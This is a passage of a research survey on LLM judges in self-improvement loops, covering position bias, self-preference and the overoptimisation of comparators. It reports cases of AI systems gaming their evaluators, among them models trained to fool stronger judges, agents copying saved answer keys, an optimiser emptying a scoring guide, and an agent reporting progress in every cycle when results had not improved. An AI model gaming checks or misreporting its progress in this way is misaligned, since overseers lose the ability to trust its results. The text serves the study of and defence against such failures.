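If the child's output is always shown second, the gate accepts almost every child. The final score may not reveal this, since the agents Yang and colleagues tested improved even without selection. If the child's output is always shown first, the gate rejects almost every child, and the search makes little progress. A builder can check for both problems by giving the gate two outputs from the same parent and counting how often the one in the child's position wins.

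### What each remedy costs

Random order needs no extra calls. It keeps position from systematically helping or hurting the child, but many verdicts still depend on which slot the child is randomly given. In the example, the gate accepts fewer than twice as many helpful changes as harmful ones, compared with more than four times as many when the comparator has no position bias.

Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares systems that look up documents before answering, counts a win only when the same system wins in both orders. A gate with this rule accepts very few harmful changes, but it also rejects half of the helpful ones, because most of its comparisons end in a tie.

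The gate that Liu and colleagues use accepts the child when it wins as many questions as the parent. This can't happen with three forced choices, but it happens often once split verdicts count as ties, and the same rule then accepts 80% of worthless changes. A builder who adds a swap to such a gate should also require the child to win more questions than the parent.

A tie is the right verdict when two outputs are equally good, but it loses information when one is better. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found this trade-off with a different bias, a preference for answers with citations. Stricter instructions to ignore citations reduced the rate at which worse answers won from as much as 50.5% to zero, but some of them also produced ties on pairs where human annotators had agreed that one answer was better.

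Averaging can keep some of what an agreement rule discards, provided that the comparator gives graded verdicts. *UPA* (2026) describes a prompt-improving loop in which the judge rates each pair on a five-point scale, once in each order, and the program computes

score = ½ × [s(A, B) + 6 − s(B, A)]

If the judge gives a 4 in both orders, it has favored the same position each time, and the average is a neutral 3 once the second score is reversed to account for the swap. If it gives a 5 and then a 3, the average is 4, so some of the preference remains. With plain win-or-lose verdicts, averaging gains nothing over requiring agreement, because a split gives each side half a win.

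Averaging also makes a biased comparator look less discerning than it is. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two answers are nearly equal in quality, averaging shrinks a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good answers. Randomizing the order has the same effect. For the comparator in the example, D² is 0.64, so about 36% of its apparent sensitivity remains. Most real judges lose much less. Among 15 judges, the median kept 93% after averaging, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

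To avoid this loss, *OSCAR* adds the bias to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ(s₁ − s₂) + β

The scores s₁ and s₂ measure the quality of the two candidates, γ is the judge's sensitivity, and β is its pull towards the first slot. The full model also has terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family. Once the program knows β, it can give more weight to verdicts that go against the judge's pull. In the running example, suppose the child is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. A win from the favoured second slot makes "better" only 1.25 times as likely as "worse", while a win from the first slot makes it 5.9 times as likely.

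On four collections of judgments, the position term reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts by 14% to 23%. On one of them, it also moved GPT-4 above an early Claude model, matching the ranking from human votes. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) say in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that the fit takes a negligible fraction of the computation used in one round of judging.

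The fit needs data that can distinguish the quality gap from the order bias. *BayesJudge* explains that one order reveals only their sum, while the second order reverses the sign of the bias and so separates the two. If a loop always shows the child second, its record looks the same whether the children are better or the comparator favors the second slot. The exact condition, given in *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), is that the comparisons must include a closed circuit around which the order effects don't cancel. Not every pair has to appear in both orders. A line of versions, each compared only with its predecessor and in one order, contains no circuit, so no amount of such data will reveal the bias.

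Other remedies change the judge. *JudgeLM* (2023) calls judging twice a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable, and instead trains the judge on copies of its examples with the answers swapped. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes training that rewards a judge both for being correct and for reaching the same verdict in both orders. Both approaches require access to the model's weights and examples with trusted verdicts. A less demanding step is to have the judge write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair, which reduced swap errors by 16% in one of Feng and colleagues' tests.

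Removing position bias doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders and stress that a judge can still disagree with people once the order effect is gone. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested how much removing the bias helps when a judge scores one text at a time, where the bias concerns the order in which the marking guide lists the possible scores. They compared ten different orders with ten repeats of one fixed order, so both methods used the same number of calls. Varying the order detectably improved agreement with human ratings in eight of twelve tests, mainly for strongly biased judges. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones, and three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit. This is only indirect evidence about comparisons, but it suggests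 measuring a comparator's bias before doubling the number of calls.

### Which published loops swap the order

Several of the loops already described guard against position bias. Duel-Evolve discards split verdicts, SERL swaps the order in half of its comparisons, and the all-pairs training that Aggarwal and colleagues tested shows every pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues' definition of their gate doesn't specify an order or a swap.

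That matters for their test with outside judges, where one of the two replacement comparators was Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that nearly always chose the second summary in the *BayesJudge* data. If Haiku also favored the second output on their tasks, and the child always came second, the gate would have accepted almost every close child, and the gains would be weak evidence of Haiku's judgment. Its preference may have been weaker or reversed on those tasks, as it was for other models when the texts changed from passages to essays. Rerunning the gate on the stored outputs with the order reversed would show how many of its decisions depended on the order.

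## When a judge favours its own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is harder to detect than position bias, which can be exposed by swapping the order of the two answers. A strong model may keep picking its own answers because they are better, so measuring self-preference requires an independent assessment of their quality.

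A result in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a judge appears to favour its own work can depend on which judges it is compared with. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons. Llama picked Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same comparisons, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But a panel of three other models picked Qwen's answers in 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama favoured its own.

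### Separating bias from quality

Chen and colleagues call the panel's verdicts gold judgments. They measure self-preference as the share of wins a judge gives its own answers minus the share the panel gives them. In Bradley–Terry terms, if δ is the true lead of the judge's answer and b is the undeserved bonus it receives, the measure is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

A bonus of 0.5 for the judge's own answer adds 12 percentage points to that answer's win rate when the two answers are equally good, but only about 2 points when the judge's answer already leads by 3. Results from different pairs of models are therefore not directly comparable.

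In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, the bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge that only guessed would show an apparent bias of 42 points if its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, because guessing would make them win 50%. The panel is imperfect too, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

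In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for guessing by the judge. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. A judge that is only guessing should be equally likely to choose either inferior answer over the rival's, so only the difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference.

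Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would report remained. The remainder varied widely, as in these results for Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
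| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

With this control, the larger models are more biased. They also have fewer wrong answers to favour, with 50 for the largest model here and 173 for the smallest. Consistent with this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models favour their own answers more, mostly because those answers are better, and that the harmful part of this preference persists on questions the judge answers badly.

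A judge that works out its own solution before judging might also choose its own wrong answer just because it made the same mistake again. Roytburg and colleagues tested this using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so shared mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid gold labels in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models in both orders, and a win counted only if the model chose its own answer both times. The baseline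 came from pairs of equal answers written by other models, with one answer in each pair chosen in advance as the target.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a target of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a target of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

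The method replaces human labels with two models' opinions, although on deliberately hard cases human experts agreed with 79.8% of its decisions about which answers were equal. A bigger problem is that the baseline doesn't remove the effect of a judge's taste for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge that always prefers bulleted lists will pick the target about half the time. If it also writes bulleted lists, it will pick its own answers much more often. The method would count this as self-preference even if the judge couldn't tell who wrote each answer.

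### Strict and generous judges

When judges give scores, differences in how strict they are can also look like self-preference, or hide it. Suppose a strict judge gives its own answer 5 and every other answer 4, while the other judges give its answer 6. The strict judge scores its own answer lower than the other judges do, even though it ranks that answer first.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models score their own and each other's answers. Most models scored their own answers higher than the other models did, but the researchers note that this gap doesn't distinguish self-preference from how strictly a model scores in general. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the scores models gave themselves correlated with accuracy at 0.538, compared with 0.904 for scores from peers. Some of the peer scores' advantage probably comes from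 averaging eleven judges, which evens out differences in strictness and random errors.

In August 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues controlled for both severity and quality in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They also removed writing style from the experiment by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

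The raw scores suggested strong biases in both directions. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted

score = baseline + β × (1 if the judge made the selection) + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

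β measures self-preference after the judge effect accounts for how harshly each judge scores and the selector effect accounts for the general quality of each model's choices. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Two judges gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings, so they barely distinguished between selections. Without them, β fell to 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

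This result is weak evidence about any individual judge's bias. When Chae and colleagues let β vary by judge, the average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the spread between judges was about half a point. Yang and colleagues found a similar mixture of positive and negative biases. A loop usually has one comparator, so a builder needs to know that model's bias, not just the average across judges.

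### Recognition, familiarity and labels

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better they became at it, the more they favoured their own summaries. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries.

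The correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues also found that the training made models more confident in their choices generally. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions, added confidence would raise both measures even if neither caused the other. Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to the same two collections of news articles. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. These results are based on only 59 to 173 summaries per test, and GPT-5 judged which were inferior, but they undermine the original evidence that these models favoured themselves at all.

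Another explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If so, a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them, and would also favour similar text from other sources.

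Chae and colleagues regard their unlabelled experiment as evidence against this, because each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But a selection of items from a list is very different from a page of prose, so the experiment doesn't rule out the effect in ordinary text. Other evidence suggests that style contributes to the bias. In the gold-judgment study by Chen and colleagues, the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style.

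Telling a judge who wrote something has a much clearer effect. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, which raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The true source made no detectable difference. Relative to their unlabelled scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label.

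A repeat with research proposals found a smaller effect, about 0.2 points out of ten on the overall score. The "own" label lowered the proposals' feasibility scores, so it doesn't always help. These judges scored one item at a time rather than comparing pairs, but leaving authorship out of a comparator's prompt is still an easy, sensible precaution.

### Favouring related models

Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias if the two models favour similar answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set. The three original models then judged the students against each other.

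The leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges do on average. For two equally good students, a score of 20% means that each judge picks its own student in 60% of comparisons instead of 50%. When GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the training answers for Mistral-7B students, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers.

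| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

So replacing a judge with a close sibling leaves over a third of the effect. A judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a leakage score of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. These low scores may mean that neither judge was biased, but they could also occur if both favoured the same style, because the score measures only how far two judges differ. In that case, swapping one judge for the other would change little. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about panels, where adding judges dilutes self-preference only if they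 differ from the model that wrote the answers.

Judges seem to favour their own students' answers because of the style, not because they recognise who wrote them. The judges correctly picked out their own student's answer from a pair between 30% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

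Leakage also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student imitated the judge's answers and 5.2% when it learned from the judge's pairwise verdicts through DPO. This is mildly reassuring for loops that train on comparisons, although the experiment covered one round of training and such loops run several.

Attempts to reduce the bias have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested several with GPT-4 as the judge, using human-labelled comparisons that involved models trained on GPT-4's answers. Warning the judge in its prompt did not help, and asking it to reason first reduced the error measure only from 17.8 to 15.6. Estimating the bias on separate examples and correcting for it reduced the error measure to 7.3. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict works well, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it made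 some judges, especially Qwen models, more biased.

### When the bias cancels

Most of these experiments compare answers from different models. In a typical self-improvement loop, one model produces both the parent's and the child's outputs, so any bonus for authorship goes to both. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus u to its own text, plus s for each unit of a style it likes. If q is a candidate's quality and x the amount of that style in its output, the log-odds that the child wins are

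(q_child + u + s·x_child) − (q_parent + u + s·x_parent) = (q_child − q_parent) + s(x_child − x_parent)

The authorship bonus cancels out, however large it is, because parent and child both receive it, but the style bonus cancels out only if both have the same amount of the style. A modest preference for confident, orderly prose is therefore a greater risk to a loop than a strong preference for anything the judge's own model wrote.

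For example, suppose each revision leaves quality unchanged but moves the style one step up or down with equal probability, and one step is worth 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A child with more of the favoured style wins 62% of verdicts and passes a best-of-three gate 68% of the time, compared with 32% for a child with less of it. After 50 rounds, the agent has moved about nine steps towards the style on average. The comparator would then prefer its latest output to its first 99% of the time, although the quality had not changed. The same bonus can also hide a loss of quality, because a child that is 0.3 worse but one step closer to the favoured style still wins 55% of verdicts.

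The authorship bonus skews the comparison when the candidates have different authors. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring with a model screening the résumés. Applicants whose résumés were written by that model were shortlisted 23% to 60% more often than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Preferences between different models' résumés were less consistent. A loop that starts from a human-written program and shows the source code to the comparator could give its first model-written child a similar advantage. That advantage would mostly disappear in later rounds, when the parent is also model-written.

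### Self-bias over repeated revisions

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known evidence that the bias grows over repeated revisions. In its main experiment, a model translated a sentence into English from one of four languages that models handle less well, including Yoruba. The model then listed the errors in its translation and revised it. The program kept the revision only if the model scored it higher. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, and bias was the model's score minus the true score.

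For translations from Yoruba, a human rater scored 50 examples before refinement and 50 after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve. One sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and in its second revision as "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both times.

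Part of this growth would occur without favouritism. Even if a judge's errors are random, keeping only the higher-scoring revisions also selects those it happened to overrate. In Xu and colleagues' data, when Llama 2 7B picked the best of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. If 32 candidates were equally good and the judge's random errors had a standard deviation of five points, selection alone would inflate the winning score by about ten points.

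The initial bias of 8 to 20 points would also mostly cancel in a pairwise gate, but the gain from revisions that look better without being better carries over.

Another test suggests that style accounts for some of this gain. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini translations by an unrelated system and asked each model to rewrite them in its own style without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. The rewriting lowered the quality, but all three models' ratings became more inflated. A builder could run the same test on a comparator by pairing answers with paraphrases from the agent's model and counting how often the paraphrase wins.

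The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Pride and Prejudice* as evidence that training on self-generated rewards amplifies self-preference. However, the cited experiment varied only the number of candidates the model chose from, and did not train a model on the winners. It therefore supports the claim that selection amplifies self-preference, but not that training does.

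*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a newer pilot with a longer-running agent. The agent repeatedly changed a piece of work. Simulated users, whose responses the agent could not see, determined whether each change helped. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. A gate that relied on these reports accepted every change, and the work ended 19% below its best level.

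Using a stronger judge that read the full work, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts did not solve the problem. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success was visible in the work itself, the same judge accepted no false improvements. In this pilot, the judge's errors seem to have come more from not seeing how users responded to the agent's work than from favouring it.

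## What happens when a search optimises against the comparator

A loop can also exploit comparator errors other than a preference for a particular style. Suppose a comparator judges ordinary work well but always prefers outputs with one odd feature, which appears in one candidate in 1,000. Someone judging a single pair will almost never see the problem. A search has about a 10% chance of producing the feature if it tries 100 candidates and a 63% chance if it tries 1,000, and it is almost certain to produce it with 5,000. The gate then keeps that candidate and later revisions build on it, so a single wrong verdict can lead the agent to produce the feature every time.

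Comparator exploitation occurs when an agent wins more comparisons because of the comparator's errors, not because its work is better. The agent doesn't need to know about an error to exploit it, because the search tries many outputs and keeps those that win. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that every evaluator has such errors because it compresses many qualities into one result. A valid proof and a convincing fake, for example, may get the same score. Strong search also pushes an agent towards unusual outputs, which were rare in the evaluator's training data and which it judges least reliably.

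### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring this effect requires a true score that the search has no access to. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, created one by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

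The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve in each case:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how quickly true quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement.

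For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, true quality would peak when the answer with the highest proxy score was picked from about 147 answers. Picking from 60,000 would raise the winner's proxy score but lose about a third of the peak gain in true quality. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

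The proxies ranged in size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies and more labels allowed higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not exploit the proxy any more. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

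Random error alone can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When true quality and the comparator's error have equal variance, a candidate that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. More selection therefore still improves true quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. True quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, for example if they are larger in unusual outputs.

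The proxies in these experiments were trained on comparisons but scored each answer separately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, with GPT-4's win rates as the gold measure. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

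### Prompted judges under pressure

A prompted language model used as a judge can fail in the same way, even when it has the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a judge three times its size to check each answer against the solution. The model learned to fool the judge, and its true reward collapsed.

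The collapse coincided with a jump in the size of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its reward. They prevented the collapse in that run by penalising large gradients. Their theory doesn't cover a judge that is wrong about a broad range of answers, such as one that consistently favours length.

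Using a much stronger judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, given enough training, learned to produce patterns that fooled two far stronger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Models trained with judges that reason before deciding scored higher with a gold-standard judge than models trained with judges that don't. But training with reasoning judges could also produce models that fool stronger judges, so a high rating from a stronger judge is weak evidence that the work is better.

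A larger agent may exploit its reward less often without becoming safe to optimise. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using a crude rule that scored only the form of the reply. A separate, much larger model judged the results. It classed 42.6% of replies from the smallest trained model as exploits, against 18.3% for one sixteen times the size. The judge still rated 54.9% of the larger trained model's replies worse than that model's replies from before training. Exploits were more common among replies whose reward had risen than among replies overall, so training was creating new failures. The reward was a fixed rule, and a comparator might have different weaknesses.

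A loop can also make its output worse without exploiting anything. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model turn pictures of tables into web code. The same model then listed errors in its output and revised it seven times. Kim scored each version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1, and the loop had no access to these scores. On 476 financial tables, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 41.6% of tables getting worse and 23.9% getting better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average stayed flat.

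When Kim removed the judge's feedback and only asked for improvements, the decline was the same size on the 99 tables that completed both runs, so the judge's advice wasn't the main cause. The model tended to rewrite correct tables to fit its own standard of good web code, which sometimes differed from the dataset's convention. Some of the eight versions were better than the first, but no rule based on the judge's scores improved on the first version in both datasets. The judge was mostly uninformative, though a team that saw only the falling quality might have blamed exploitation.

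### Predicting which weakness training will find

A builder who has tested a judge may know several of its weaknesses but not which of them will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted this before training began. Their judges saw the correct answer to a mathematics problem and decided whether a model's answer matched it. Some judges also accept certain answers that contain no mathematics. For each of 14 known kinds of such answers, the researchers calculated

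exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers in each training step, p is how often the model produces that kind of answer before training, and f is how often the judge accepts it. N was 256. If the model produces a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the pattern earns about five undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces only 0.3% of the time earns fewer than one.

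The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the seven judges had between half a billion and 35 billion parameters. On its own, the model produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore first used fine-tuning to plant the patterns at rates they controlled, then trained the model with GRPO using a judge as the only reward.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the model exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the model produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first pattern in six of these runs, and the model's production rate alone would have predicted it in two. In five runs, the first pattern exploited did not rank highest on either rate.

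Ten further runs tested the method more severely. In four of them, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four. In the other six, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, chosen so that the prediction from exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six, and the exploit appeared within the predicted range of steps.

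A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was made from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the empty answers more often. The model never exploited the safest judge, which accepted each pattern less than 0.5% of the time.

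All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so an accepted exploit has more effect on the weights when most honest attempts fail. That effect was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. An agent working near the limit of its ability may face the same pressure to exploit the comparator.

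Fixing one weakness at a time helped little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had come to dominate a run, another replaced it with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps in a run of 300. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in some runs that pattern later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often.

The main limits are that the researchers planted known patterns and used one small model, so the study could not show what a larger model might invent. The judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts, not comparisons. To adapt the idea to a pairwise gate, a builder could measure how often revisions add a given feature and how often the comparator prefers a copy with that feature when nothing else has improved. Multiplying the two rates would give a rough estimate of exposure, though nobody has validated the method in this form.

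### When the surrounding code is at fault

In a working system, a search can also exploit both the code that processes the verdicts and the labels behind them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for legal review and code assessment. This is one practitioner's report, based on private systems, one family of models and single runs on suites of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

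| What happened | What the measure showed | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder | Error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | Code that gave unreadable replies a default score |
| The optimiser deleted correct tax rules | Better agreement with the labels | A wrong label |
| Agents copied saved answer keys | 100% pass rate, against 68.1% in a clean environment | Access to old result files |
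| The optimiser filled explanations with the judge's preferred terms | Pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The judge |

In the first case, the loop was improving a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. With its guide emptied, the judge returned text the program could not read, so the program recorded a 3 on every dimension. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the gate promoted the emptied guide. Only a person noticed the error.

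In the tax case, an import error labelled a faulty contract as compliant. The agent correctly reported that required tax clauses were missing, but the judge relied on the wrong label and counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then removed the rules that had produced the correct answer, so an error that would have affected only one result in a single evaluation caused a lasting loss of ability.

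A better judge would have prevented none of the first three failures. In the first, the gate used only the distance from reference scores, not a model's verdict. This weakens the report's case against judges in particular, but it broadens the warning, because a loop can also go wrong when an external check is faulty. In the fourth case, the agent did exploit a judge, since it became no more precise at finding defects.

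The judges made serious errors of their own. One gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it had a memory leak that would crash it under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. Four attempts to improve the judge's instructions didn't help. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. On 54 codebases, that is five more matches than in the previous round and three more than with the original instructions. Humans had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) rightly warns against concluding from these results that changes to scoring guides rarely work.

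### Rules that overrule the judge

Wahi's solution is to make the judge's verdict advisory. Before any model reviews a change, a program limits how many edits it makes and how many examples it adds, and searches it for instructions to read files or run commands. The program also checks that the new prompt still loads and keeps the same output format. A model then reviews the change, but its approval can't override the program's rejection. Finally, the program reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

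Other safeguards act on the environment. Test agents can't read files, and each suite includes a case that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score sets off an investigation. Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the optimiser.

Over about 50 rounds, these checks recorded 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests was therefore more informative than reading the change. The count of 13 should be treated with some caution because it includes the emptied scoring guide, which the early system had promoted. Wahi also had no matching run without the checks, so the report can't show how much they improved the final agents.

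The "deterministic" checks also depend partly on the judge. In the contract suites, the judge model decides whether each output passes, and the program then compares the old and new pass rates by a fixed rule. Switching to the judge's preferred terms raised a pass rate of this kind, so the rerun would probably have kept the change.

### Are comparisons harder to exploit than scores?

Comparisons should offer some protection. As with the authorship bonus, an error that raises every score equally cancels out. Ranking also limits how much an exploit can gain from an extreme score. In a GRPO group of eight, if one answer scores very high and the other seven score the same, the high scorer gets a weight of about 2.5. If the reward is instead each answer's win rate and the comparator puts all eight in a clear order, the winner gets about 1.5, however far ahead it is.

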